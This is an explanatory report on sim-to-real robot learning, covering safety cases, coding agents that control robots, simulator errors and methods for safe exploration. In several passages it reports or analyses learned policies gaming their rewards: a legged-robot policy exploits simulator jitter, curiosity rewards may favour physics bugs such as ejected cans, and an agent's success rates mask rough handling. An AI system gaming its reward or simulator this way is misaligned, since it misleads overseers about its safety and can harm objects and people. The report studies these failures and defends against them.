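According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a policy that exploits a simulator's errors can endanger the real robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. The first real trials should therefore run at low speed and with a low force limit, while a person watches with a stop button within reach. But a gentle strike will not carry the puck to the goal, so the engineers eventually have to raise the speed in steps. They should also include the limits in the simulation. Otherwise, when the limiter cuts a command short on the real robot, the robot may move in a way that the policy was never trained on.

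### What is allowed to change after the tests

A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The safety case for a robot trained in simulation depends on what the engineers install.

They may install a *fixed task policy*, like the one that opens doors. The network no longer changes and the curiosity reward is off, so the robot runs the same policy that passed the tests. The safety case has to show that the real doors are similar enough to the tested ones, and that the robot stops safely when they are not.

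A *fixed exploration policy* does not change either, but it is meant to touch objects whose properties are unknown. One example, from Aoyama and colleagues, is the policy that nudges a puck before the strike. Tests with typical objects are not enough, because a push that is harmless to a puck can tip over a wine glass. The safety case has to cover the most fragile object the robot might meet, or show that something keeps such objects out of its reach. Engineers can make this easier by limiting the force of each exploratory touch and the total time spent exploring.

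A *robot that keeps learning* is the hardest to justify as safe. Each update produces an untested policy, and earlier successful trials are evidence only about the earlier policy. If the curiosity reward is still on, the robot will also keep moving towards whatever its training did not cover. *Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that any system that explores after deployment must sometimes choose actions that are not the best it knows, and that some of these could be catastrophic. The safety case therefore has to rest on protections that work whatever the policy does, such as a hard limit on force, a separate fallback policy that takes over in danger, or a person who can intervene.

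Human supervisors get tired, react slowly and are expensive, which limits how long and how widely a robot can train under supervision, according to *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026). In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a second robot does part of the job by protecting a small humanoid while it learns, detecting its failures and resetting it. This setup cannot yet support a full-sized humanoid, which is too heavy.

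### A coding agent with its own simulator

Amodei and colleagues posed the problem of how a system that alternates between learning and deployment can safely update its policy using plentiful but imperfect simulated data and scarce but accurate real data. *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, September 2026) describes a robot that combines both kinds of data with very few real trials. Its learner is a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. The main experiments used Claude Fable 5.1.

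The agent first builds a simulation of the workspace from a photograph, a written description and a library of 3D shapes. The simulation only has to be roughly right. The agent also starts a toolbox, with a program file of functions for seeing and moving, and a document that explains how to use them and where they fail.

In the first stage, the agent works only in simulation. It invents tasks, varies the objects' positions, mass and friction, and writes a test for success in each case. It then picks one weakness in the results and revises the toolbox until it does better, rechecking older tasks to avoid losing earlier skills. Four copies of this process run in parallel for 20 rounds each. The agent has no numerical curiosity reward, but it looks for tasks that its toolbox cannot yet handle.

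The second stage allows five trials on the real robot for each task. After each trial, the agent goes through the following steps.

1. It replays the same program in simulation and corrects the simulator until it reproduces the behaviour that mattered, such as a missed grasp.
2. It writes down several possible explanations for what went wrong and prepares four repairs.
3. It tries each repair, and the unchanged toolbox, in a replay of the real trial and in five new simulated scenes. That makes about 30 simulated runs for one real one.
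4. It chooses a repair, or keeps the old toolbox, and uses it in the next real trial.

The five trials take about 10 minutes of robot time per task, and a person resets the scene between them. Hu and colleagues then stopped changing the toolbox and tested it ten times on each of three tasks with a two-armed robot: putting four plates into a container, folding a towel in half, and scanning the barcodes of two objects before putting them away. They compared SimEX with their own versions of earlier methods.

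| Preparation | Plates | Towel | Barcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the agent writes a program at once | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Five real trials, no simulation | 2/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Simulation, no real trials | 0/10 | 2/10 | 0/10 |
| Written skills from simulation, then five real trials | 2/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| SimEX | 10/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |

SimEX succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, and the best alternative succeeded in 3. This gap is too large to be explained by chance, but the success rate for each task is uncertain because each had only ten trials. For example, 8 successes out of 10 are consistent with a true success rate from about 49 to 94 per cent.

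To test which parts of the method matter, Hu and colleagues replaced the real robot with a second simulator and ran 25 trials of each of seven barcode tasks. SimEX succeeded in 85 per cent of these trials. Success fell to 58 per cent when the agent made repairs after each trial without testing them in simulation, and to 24 per cent when it had practised towards a fixed target in the first stage instead of inventing its own tasks. Open-ended practice therefore helped even though the final tasks were specific. However, the simulated skills almost always failed on the first trial in the new environment, and most of the improvement came after a single trial and repair.

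*RoboBridge* (2026) also reports that skills from simulation gave real robots a useful start and reduced the physical exploration they needed. The evidence for SimEX comes from one type of robot and shows that rehearsal can reduce the number of real trials to five. It does not show how safe those trials are, because it counts successful trials, not collisions or excessive forces.

SimEX also does not fit neatly into any of the three safety cases. During the five real trials, the robot is still learning, with a person present. Afterwards the toolbox is fixed, but the language model uses it to write a new program for every attempt. Someone who approves the toolbox has therefore not tested the program that will move the robot, and would need to run each new program in simulation first or rely on limits built into the robot.

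## What can go wrong on a real robot after a successful simulation?

A policy can pass every simulated test and still drop or break the first real object it touches, because a simulator only approximates the physics. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* separates two quantities. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated and the real surroundings, in physics, sensing and control. The *performance gap* is the difference in how well one policy π does in each:

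G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here J is the policy's average reward. If success earns 1 point, and the policy succeeds in 95 per cent of simulated trials and 60 per cent of real ones, the performance gap is 0.35. A large reality gap does not always produce a large performance gap. An error in the simulator's table friction hardly affects a robot that lifts a puck, but it ruins a shot at a distant goal.

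### Where simulated touch differs from real touch

When a real finger presses on a carton, both surfaces deform, the friction varies with sliding speed, and the contact can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. To save computing time, simulators usually reduce contact to a few points with simple springs and friction laws. They also check for collisions only at intervals, so with a check every 4 milliseconds, a finger moving at 0.5 m/s can be 2 mm inside an object before the simulator detects the collision.

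| | Usual simulation | Reality | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Perfectly rigid | They dent and bend | The grip slips |
| Friction | A fixed value | It varies with speed and over time | The robot overshoots |
| Touch sensors | Ideal readings | Noise and calibration errors | The robot applies the wrong force |
| Motors | Instant response | Delays, play in the gears | The robot squeezes for too long |
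| Robot's body | Never changes | It wears and heats up | Performance drifts |

Small deformations can determine whether a grip holds. In *PGDG* (2026), a two-armed robot handled a cardboard object that its simulator had modeled as rigid. The real cardboard compressed and its edges rounded, which reduced the effective friction and changed the direction of the contact forces. Unexpected slipping was the main cause of failure in all four real-world tasks, each with 40 trials.

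Delays matter most with stiff objects. If a gripper closing at 5 cm/s takes 60 milliseconds longer to stop than it did in simulation, its fingers travel another 3 mm. That adds 1.5 N of force on an object with a stiffness of 500 N/m, and 30 N on one twenty times as stiff, unless the motor reaches its limit first.

Touch sensors are hard to simulate because, as *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) explains, the program has to model both how contact deforms the sensor and how the sensor turns that deformation into a signal. Sideways forces, which help a robot notice that an object is slipping, are especially hard to simulate. *Beyond Binary* (2026) leaves them out because the simulated values were unreliable. *TactileLab* (2026) includes them but assumes that the sensor's soft surface sticks to the object, and calls simulating slip an open problem. A policy trained under that assumption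 cannot learn to measure friction by letting an object slide a little between its fingers.

Some touch policies do transfer to real robots. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) moved a policy for a many-fingered hand to real hardware without further training. The policy's designers had first modelled the touch sensors and motors in simulation and varied the friction, damping and bounciness of contacts.

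### Measuring and narrowing the gap

The performance gap can only be measured with real trials. A cheaper check, the *offline replay error*, needs only a recording. The researcher feeds the real robot's recorded commands into the simulator and compares the two paths:

E = (1/T) Σ ‖s_sim − s_real‖²

where s is the state of the robot and the objects at each of T time steps. Researchers can also compare single contacts. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026) does this with 3D-printed mechanisms containing springs. Its simulated force curves had the same shape as the measured ones and ranked the springs in the same order.

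A low replay error does not guarantee a useful simulator, because a new policy may reach states that the recording doesn't cover. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) studied neural networks that simulate a four-legged robot by predicting its next state. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of a published network on data from a separate physics engine. All 18 predicted that engine's motion more accurately than the original network did over one and eight prediction steps, yet 13 produced policies that failed to walk properly. A better check was to run a trusted walking policy inside each network and measure how well the policy followed commands. Singh warns that this check may mostly measure how far a copy has moved from the original.

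Engineers can narrow the gap by fitting the simulator to real measurements, or by training a network to correct the simulator's errors. They can also use sensors that are easier to simulate, such as depth cameras instead of colour ones, and run the robot more slowly so that delays and contact errors matter less. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* describes a perfect match as neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy can succeed by tolerating the differences.

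### When the physics engine is wrong

Policies can also learn to exploit a simulator's errors. Lupu and colleagues found that a policy for their four-legged robot earned high rewards in simulation by rapidly jittering the robot's feet, a movement the real robot could not reproduce.

A physics error can also change a policy's score even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit it. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, investigated trials in which a robot put an object into a container and the object then shot out. In one trial, a can accelerated from 0.2 to 22 m/s in a single step without the robot touching it. The physics engine, PhysX, had wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall. A fixed threshold made the engine treat some very small triangles in the wall as having no area, which caused an error in its distance calculation.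 The false overlap was typically 21.5 mm, and the engine removed it within one 4-millisecond step, which requires a speed of 5.4 m/s.

On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures included such an ejection. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the same actions but limited the ejection speed, 21 of those 40 failures became successes. The error had also sometimes helped the policy, since 10 of the 19 successes that included an ejection became failures. With the threshold corrected, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new trials, compared with 89 before, and five policies ranked in the same order as on a real robot.

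Running the policy in a second simulator can expose this kind of error. In a test with the can in 300 resting positions, it flew out of the basket 91 per cent of the time in PhysX and 5 per cent of the time in another engine, MuJoCo. But researchers have to look for such problems. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. The papers that reported how far a hand sank into the object it held had not measured this in the simulation that produced the motion.

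### Why curiosity may seek out errors

A policy rewarded for surprise could benefit from any error in the simulated physics that its models fail to predict, while an ordinary policy benefits only from errors that help with its task. If a world model predicts that a can will stay at rest, ejecting the can at 22 m/s produces a prediction error 110 times as large as nudging it at 0.2 m/s. The reward is the square of the error, so it is about 12,000 times as large for the ejection. Rewards for moving objects to new places have the same weakness, and a researcher who judges exploration by how far objects travel would count the ejection as a success.

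This is an inference from the formulas, and the closest documented case comes from video games. *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2021) describes 320 game characters that were rewarded for reaching places the group had rarely visited. In an early version of the map, characters got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky, a fault the researchers had not planted. The paper does not show that the reward made the characters return to the gap, though being thrown somewhere new would have earned them a reward.

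A reward for ensemble disagreement should fade once the models have learned in simulation that cans fly out of baskets. The models' predictions then match each other but are wrong for real cans, and a policy that plans with them may avoid placing real cans in baskets or try to launch them.

The same tendency could help engineers find errors before a real trial. In *CCPT*, Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022) used Random Network Distillation, the novelty reward described earlier, to flag unusual routes through a game for its designers to check. A roboticist could similarly inspect the simulated episodes that earned the most curiosity reward.

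### Hazards that the simulator leaves out

In a simulator that treats every object as rigid, a dropped wine glass bounces. If the simulator has no liquids, a full cup can tip over without spilling. The robot cannot learn to avoid shattering or spilling in these simulators, because neither happens. Domain randomization doesn't help, because no value of mass or friction makes a rigid glass break. Disagreement within an ensemble of models doesn't reveal the risk either, because all the models have learned to predict that glasses survive. A second simulator helps only if it simulates the missing breakage or spills.

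Singh trained networks to simulate walking, using a published recording of 10,000 steps without a fall. At most 0.2 per cent of the episodes the networks simulated ended in a fall, but policies trained in those simulations fell in all 80 episodes in a physics engine. When Singh penalised actions for which the predictions disagreed, one policy stood still and the other fell every time. Singh did not use a real robot, so the experiments show what can happen when a simulator lacks a hazard, but not how often real robots fall.

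Engineers can approximate a hazard that the simulation lacks, for instance by ending a trial whenever the force on a glass exceeds 5 N. To do this, they must anticipate the hazard and know roughly what force is safe.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence:

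p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even a failure rate of 0.1 per cent may be too high, because a robot that handles 200 objects a day would fail about once every five days.

The formula also requires the trials to be independent. Singh at first treated 3,200 overlapping stretches of motion as separate evidence, although they came from only 4 independent stretches. Four trials without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 53 per cent. Similarly, 3,000 simulated grasps of ten objects provide little evidence about an eleventh object.

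Choosing a policy by its test record makes that record weaker evidence of the policy's reliability. If 20 policies each fail once in 1,000 trials on average, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them completes 3,000 trials without a failure. The engineers therefore need to run new trials on the policy they select.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to the conditions in the simulator. If 2 per cent of the objects in a real kitchen are thin, breakable glasses, which the simulator does not represent, and the robot breaks a quarter of those it handles, that alone gives a failure rate of 0.5 per cent. This is five times the bound from 3,000 trials without a failure, and running 3 million simulated trials would not reduce that rate.

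### A coding agent in paused time

Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRUA*, gave a coding agent direct access to the standard control software of simulated robots. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, wrote its own programs for seeing and moving, without robot training or practice on the tasks. It succeeded in 99 per cent of 700 trials on one set of tasks, 87 per cent of 800 on another, and 39 per cent on a harder set of kitchen tasks.

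The simulation paused while the agent generated a response, as is common in such tests, but objects around a real robot can keep moving. GPT-6 Astra typically took 14 seconds to respond in Yang's experiments, long enough for a can rolling at 10 cm/s to travel 1.4 metres. Programs that react to sensor readings as they run can avoid some of this delay, but the agent ran such programs in only half of the episodes on the first two sets of tasks.

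Chu and colleagues analysed 413 failures and attributed 100 of them to the agent's errors in perception, control or waiting. In one, the calculation of the arm's joint angles switched to a different solution and sent the simulated hand below the table. A real arm would have hit the table top. Other failures had less to do with the agent, such as those caused by success rules that its instructions had not mentioned.

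Success rates can also hide rough handling. In one simulated trial, the agent missed a ketchup bottle, knocked it over, worked out how it was lying and then placed it upright in a basket. A real glass bottle might have broken at the first attempt. The agent sometimes wrote its own force limits, but nothing guaranteed that these limits were present or correct. Chu and colleagues therefore call for motion limits, collision checks and emergency stops that work independently of the agent's code.

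### Testing policies inside generated video

A *video world model* generates the images that a camera would record if a robot carried out given actions. Researchers can test a policy in this generated video instead of on a real robot, and have a person or another model judge whether the policy succeeded. The world model learns from recordings, so nobody has to enter the mass and friction of every object.

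The success rates that a learned model predicts can correlate strongly with real ones. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared predicted and real success rates for six policies, each over the same 90 sessions, and found a correlation of 0.98. With only six policies, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.85. The model also received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so the policies did not have to react to the generated images. *PlayWorld* (2026), whose model learned from a robot's unsupervised play, reports a correlation of 0.88, based on 20 real trials per policy. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), whose model generates touch readings as well as images, extra training on the physical state of the scene raised the average correlation from 0.60 to 0.89.

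A high correlation between predicted and real success rates does not mean the predictions are accurate. If three policies succeed 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the time in reality and 60, 70 and 80 per cent in the generated video, the correlation is a perfect 1. The errors tend to be optimistic. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were, though the comparison had only five real trials for each policy and task. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that generated videos sometimes showed a failed grasp as a completed one, especially for policies that rarely succeeded. Its training method cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator.

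A video model can even rank policies in the wrong order. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models reversed the real order of two policies when they generated each video in only two refinement steps. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new situations or exploits an error in the video. A curious policy is likely to visit new situations and may exploit such errors, so this kind of test suits it poorly unless the model's training data included similar exploration.

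Predicting success alone is also not enough for a robot that handles fragile objects. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a test model should reproduce a policy's risks as well as its ranking and success rate. A video can show a glass standing safely on a shelf without revealing how hard the gripper squeezed it. In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "predictive safety illusion" for a confident but wrong prediction that makes a dangerous action look certified as safe.

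### Does real contact have to come first?

Simulating first is arguably the wrong order, because a simulator needs an object's mass, friction and stiffness, and a robot often has to touch the object to find them. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* describes methods that build the simulation from real data. *Real-IKEA* (2026), which simulates furniture, treats accurate contact geometry and calibrated resistance as prerequisites for robust policies.

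The first real contact can be gentle and brief. ASID planned a single real episode in a rough simulation, then used that episode to fit its simulator. Phys2Real corrected its first guess while pushing. The later simulation doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. The survey cites research in which models accurate mainly around high-reward situations led to better control than uniformly accurate ones.

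I find the reply convincing for mass and for friction at low speed.

It is weaker for properties that change with force or speed. Cardboard that stays rigid under 5 N may dent under 20 N, and a friction value measured in a slow push may not hold for a fast strike. New data can also make a learned simulator worse. In Singh's experiments, 20 training updates on data from the target physics stopped the published network from producing walking policies.

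Engineers can alternate between simulation and the real robot. They plan a gentle probe in a rough simulator, carry it out on the robot, use the result to correct the simulator, and only then allow slightly more force or speed. This works for properties that a robot can measure without doing damage, but not for the force at which a particular glass breaks, because the only direct test destroys the glass. That limit has to come from tests on similar glasses or from a cautious guess.

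## How can a robot explore safely in the real world?

Curiosity and caution make a robot respond to uncertainty in opposite ways. Suppose a robot is about to squeeze an unfamiliar cup, and its world models predict anything from 2 to 20 N of force on its fingers. Curiosity would lead it to squeeze, because the models disagree and the result would teach it something, but a robot guided only by curiosity will sooner or later break things. Caution alone would keep the robot away from any cup that might break, so it would never find out which cups are sturdy.

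TACEX, the method that rewards curiosity about touch, includes nothing to make the robot cautious. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that seeking contact "does not itself enforce safe contact forces" or keep the robot from disturbing other nearby objects. They name explicit safety constraints as a possible remedy on real hardware, but have not tested any with TACEX.

### Limits outside the learned policy

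The simplest protection is a limit that the policy cannot override. A separate controller checks every command, reduces speeds and forces that are too high, keeps the arm inside its workspace and stops the robot when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. This controller works the same way whether the command comes from an untrained network, a curious policy or a program that a language model has just written.

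The International Organization for Standardization revised its safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, including emergency stops, speed-limit monitoring, mechanical and software limits on where the robot can move, and limits on power and force (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers complete installations and adds limits for contact between a robot and a person (ISO, 2025). According to IBF Solutions, a safety consultancy, these limits distinguish between contact that clamps part of the body and contact that only pushes it aside. They cover pressure as well as force, because a sharp edge can injure someone with little force.

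The standard applies to factories, warehouses and laboratories, but not to household products or service robots that the public can approach, so it doesn't cover a robot exploring a family kitchen. Even in a laboratory, the contact limits protect people, not objects, and a force that is harmless to a hand can break a wine glass.

A curious robot is also hard to assess under the standard. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only a whole application, including the objects the robot handles and the program it runs, can be shown to be safe for people to work alongside. The same task can be more or less dangerous depending on whether the load is, for example, a small hot bolt or a large box of paper tissues. A robot that picks up unfamiliar objects and rewrites its own policy keeps changing both the objects and the program, so engineers would have to assess the whole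 range of objects and movements that the outer limits allow.

A force limit also takes effect late, because the fingers need time to stop. With the 60-millisecond delay from the earlier gripper example, fingers closing on a rigid cup with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m must move slower than 1.7 mm per second to keep the extra force below 1 N. The force limit therefore protects the cup only if the fingers also have a speed limit. A person with a stop button is even slower, and if they take half a second to react, an arm moving at 25 cm per second travels another 12.5 cm. The button can therefore end a bad trial but will rarely prevent the first collision.

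Low limits on motor force also rule out useful tasks that briefly require a large force, such as hammering a nail or turning a stiff lever. Engineers who want the robot to be forceful only when necessary have to build gentleness into its learning as well.

### Curiosity about gentle contact

An early attempt to do this came from Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They defined *impact* as the rise in force from one time step to the next:

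m = max(0, f(next) − f(now))

where f is the force on a fingertip. Pressing steadily with 20 N has no impact by this definition, but going from 0 to 20 N in a fraction of a second has a large one. The robot pays a penalty for each impact:

penalty = m / (1 + e^(−2(m − 2)))

The penalty is almost zero for light touches and close to the impact itself for hard ones.

| Rise in force in one step | Penalty |
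|---|---|
| 0.5 N | 0.02 |
| 1 N | 0.12 |
| 2 N | 1.0 |
| 4 N | 3.9 |
| 5 N | 5.0 |

A robot that has to press with 5 N receives a penalty of 5.0 if it applies the force in one jump, but only about 0.24 in total if it increases the force in ten steps of 0.5 N. At 20 steps a second, the ten steps take half a second.

This penalty does not prevent crushing. Raising the force to 50 N in a hundred small steps incurs a total penalty of about 2.4, less than the penalty for a single jump of 4 N. Huang and colleagues suggest that the same approach could penalise total force instead.

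In a test of the penalty, a simulated robot hand earned a reward for pressing a block with more than 5 N. Without the penalty, the hand learned the task quickly but hit the block hard. With the penalty, it never learned the task. It received penalties for touching things long before it first earned the reward for pressing, so it learned to avoid all contact.

Ordinary curiosity did not solve this. A reward for surprising movements led the hand to try out interesting poses in the air, where surprises carry no penalty. Huang and colleagues therefore made the hand curious about the penalty itself. Five networks learn to predict the penalty for each action, and the robot earns a reward when the actual penalty surprises them. To keep the robot from seeking out violent surprises, this reward fades as the penalty grows. The penalty and the reward for surprise together come to

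a × surprise − (1 − a) × penalty

where a falls from nearly 1 for small penalties to nearly 0 for large ones. With one of the settings they used, a is about 0.98 for an impact of 1 N and 0.02 for an impact of 4 N. A light touch therefore counts almost entirely as a chance to learn, and a hard one almost entirely as a mistake. Movements without any impact earn nothing, so the hand has no reason to stay in the air.

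With no task and no penalty, a simulated hand driven by ordinary curiosity typically had a hardest impact of 5 to 15 N in each trial. Adding the penalty reduced this to between 0 and 5 N, whether the hand was driven by ordinary curiosity or by curiosity about the penalty, but only curiosity about the penalty also led to frequent gentle touching. On the pressing task, a hand with this second kind of curiosity learned about as quickly as one without a penalty.

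The researchers then made the block fragile, so that any impact above 3 N counted as breaking it and ended the trial. A hand trained on the task reward alone broke the block a few times and then stopped touching it. Curiosity about the penalty again worked best.

The researchers repeated both tasks on a real five-fingered hand with touch sensors, training each method three times. Each run lasted 25,000 steps, or about 21 minutes of movement. With curiosity about the penalty, the hand learned the ordinary task and was the most consistent on the fragile one. With ordinary curiosity, it kept exploring its own complicated movements and struggled with even the simpler task.

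The real block was made of foam, and "breaking" it only meant that the measured force had exceeded 3 N. A glass handled the same way would have broken. The robot learned the limit partly by exceeding it, and nothing capped how often it could do so. A penalty of this kind makes rough handling rarer as training goes on, but it doesn't guarantee safety during the first few hundred touches, when the robot is roughest.

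### Pushing look-alike objects without tipping them

A robot can explore more safely if it gets a warning before damage occurs. A container that a robot pushes too high or too hard usually tilts before it falls, and the robot can measure the tilt and back off. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) used this warning to move a robot arm through rows of containers that looked the same but had different weights inside. The arm had to cross a table, and at least one container was always in the way.

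Whether a container slides or tips depends on properties the robot can't see. If the robot slowly pushes a cylinder of radius R at height h above the table, the cylinder slides when the friction coefficient is below R/h and tips when it is above. The simulated containers had a radius of 5 cm and the robot pushed them 15 cm above the table, so the threshold was 0.33. If the weight inside is 2 cm nearer the far edge, the threshold drops to 0.2, so a container with a friction coefficient between 0.2 and 0.33 tips instead of sliding. A tilted container falls over by itself once its centre of mass passes over the edge. If the weight is centred horizontally, this happens at about 27 degrees when the centre of mass is 10 cm up and about 18 degrees when it is 15 cm up. Shinde and colleagues counted any tilt beyond 18 degrees as a violation.

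Their robot estimates the danger of each position with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that predicts a value from nearby measurements and gives a margin that widens further away from them. It records its own position relative to each container, so earlier measurements stay useful after the container has moved. A position counts as safe only if

μ + βσ ≤ limit

where μ is the predicted danger, σ is the margin and β sets how cautious the robot is. The danger is mainly the tilt, plus a smaller amount for being close to the container. Leaving that smaller amount aside and taking β as 2, the robot may go where it predicts a tilt of 10 degrees with a margin of 3, because 10 + 6 is below 18. It may not go where the margin is 5, although the prediction is the same.

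The robot moves to the edge of the known safe region and takes a measurement there. If the container barely tilts, the margin beyond that point shrinks and the safe region grows. If the container tilts too readily, the robot tries another one. With several containers, a position counts as safe only if it is safe for all of them.

When a robot pushes an object of unknown weight, its arm may not end up exactly where planned. Earlier methods of this kind assumed it would, but Shinde and colleagues require safety over the whole range of places where the arm might end up. They compared two widths for this range with a version that ignored it, running 55 simulated trials of each.

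| Assumed error per 1 cm step | Reached the other side | Tilted a container too far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 50.9% |
| About 1.3 cm | 81.8% | 3.6% |
| About 1.4 cm | 76.4% | 0% |

Taking the error into account clearly made the robot safer and more successful. The small difference between the two wider settings could be due to chance. In the remaining trials, the robot neither tipped a container too far nor reached the other side. Zero violations in 55 trials is still compatible with a true violation rate of up to 5.3 per cent.

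If the robot finds no safe position worth visiting, it can also become less cautious by lowering β by 1 per cent and looking again, down to a minimum of 1.45. If the errors follow a bell curve, a position that only just passes at this minimum has about a 7 per cent chance of being unsafe. In 425 simulated trials with a wheeled robot avoiding hazards on the ground, lowering β in this way raised the success rate from 70 to 88 per cent, but also raised the violation rate from 6.8 to 9.9 per cent. The added risk may be acceptable when a robot is handling a cardboard tube but not a bottle of acid.

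On real hardware, a robot arm with a spatula pushed its way through Pringles cans filled with different amounts of rock and foam. It succeeded in an easy layout and a harder one without tipping any can too far, while an arm that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over. The researchers report no violation rate for the hardware, and two layouts are far too few to estimate one. A camera and printed markers measured each can's tilt, but a robot in an ordinary kitchen would have to judge tilt for itself. The method also doesn't account for cans bumping into each other.

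### A budget for harm

Shinde's robot has a limit for each position. Many learning methods instead set a limit for a whole trial, using a framework called a *constrained Markov decision process*. The robot receives a reward r and a separate cost c at each step, and has to solve

maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

subject to E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

where E is the average over many trials and d is the budget. The cost might be 1 for every collision, or for every moment in which the force exceeds 5 N.

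Limiting damage separately from reward prevents the robot from accepting more breaks in exchange for more successes. In the fragile-block task, a success added 5 points and a break subtracted 0.5. A careful policy that succeeds 60 per cent of the time and never breaks the block averages 3.0 points. A rough policy that succeeds 80 per cent of the time and breaks the block in the other 20 per cent averages 3.9, so reinforcement learning based on these rewards alone would favour the rough policy. A limit of 0.05 breaks per trial rules that policy out, regardless of its score.

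Many methods for solving such problems produce a policy that stays within the budget only at the end of training. Safe exploration is harder because every policy the robot tries during training must also stay within the budget, even though the robot does not yet know what its actions will do.

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) combines caution with curiosity by letting a robot explore only with policies it considers safe. The robot keeps a set of world models that fit its data so far. A policy counts as safe only if even the most pessimistic of these models predicts that unsafe behaviour will stay within a set limit. The robot then chooses the safe policy whose results it is least certain about.

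Suppose an action's safety penalty must not exceed 1. The models' worst-case predictions are 0.3 for a gentle nudge, 0.9 for a firm push and 1.8 for a fast strike. The strike would be the most informative, but it exceeds the limit, so the robot chooses the firm push, which is less predictable than the nudge. Data from the push bring the models' predictions closer together, and the worst prediction for the strike might fall to 0.8. The robot could then try it. Curiosity therefore expands the range of actions the robot can safely try, because reducing uncertainty lowers the worst-case prediction.

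The robot must start with at least one safe policy, or the set would be empty. A proof by As and colleagues shows that, under certain conditions, the robot stays within its budget in every trial, with high probability, and eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach.

The first tests of ActSafe used Gaussian processes as world models on two simple simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. ActSafe incurred no penalties for unsafe behavior during ten trials of exploration, while a version that relied on the average prediction and ignored the margin did. Because of its caution, ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the less careful versions.

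For simulated robots that see through a camera, the researchers replaced the Gaussian processes with an ensemble of neural networks. New networks with random weights cannot predict danger, so the robot first collected data for 200,000 steps, during which it was not penalised for unsafe behaviour. At 20 steps a second, this would take a real robot nearly three hours. After this warm-up, the robot broke the safety constraint much less than robots using the comparison methods, but it still broke it sometimes. As and colleagues describe the warm-up as a stand-in for data collected under supervision, and a real robot would need some other form of protection during those three hours.

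### Bold in planning, careful in action

ActSafe first explores without regard to the task, and may perform badly until that phase ends. Wendl, As and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ActSafe, avoid this with SOOPER, a method described in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (January 2026). SOOPER starts with a cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data, that does the task slowly but safely. The robot can fall back on this policy throughout learning.

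The method repeats the following steps.

1. The robot trains an ensemble of world models on all the real data it has collected.
2. It plans a new policy inside the learned model. Here disagreement between the models *adds to the reward*, so the new policy is drawn to actions with uncertain results.
3. It runs the new policy in reality. Before each action, it adds up the cost so far and the cost it expects if it takes this action and then hands over to the fallback. Here disagreement *adds to the cost*.
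4. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the fallback policy acts instead.
5. The robot adds what happened to its data and starts again.

In symbols, the check in the third step is

(cost so far) + γᵗ Q(s,a) < d

where Q(s,a) is the expected future cost, including a surcharge for disagreement at every step, and γᵗ discounts it because it lies t steps into the trial.

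The table shows how the same disagreement counts twice, using a budget of 10, no discounting, and a weight of 1 for disagreement in both places.

| | Familiar push | Unfamiliar push |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 5 | 5 |
| Disagreement | 0.5 | 3 |
| Value in planning | 5.5 | 8 |
| Cost so far | 4 | 4 |
| Expected future cost | 4 | 4 |
| Total with surcharge | 8.5 | 11 |
| What the robot does | Pushes | Hands over to the fallback |

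The unfamiliar push would be informative, but it is still over the budget. If a planned action would trigger the fallback, the planner ends the imagined trial there and credits the new policy with only a low estimate of the reward the fallback would collect from that point on. This steers the planner toward informative or high-reward actions that stay within the budget, such as a slightly gentler version of the same push. If data from the gentler push bring the disagreement about the original one below 2, the total drops below 10 and the robot may try it.

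Wendl and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, the robot stays within its budget in every trial with high probability. They also prove a limit on *regret*, the total reward the robot loses during learning compared with the best safe policy. Regret grows more slowly than the number of trials, so the average loss per trial shrinks towards zero. ActSafe's proof covers only its final policy and doesn't limit how badly the robot can perform while exploring.

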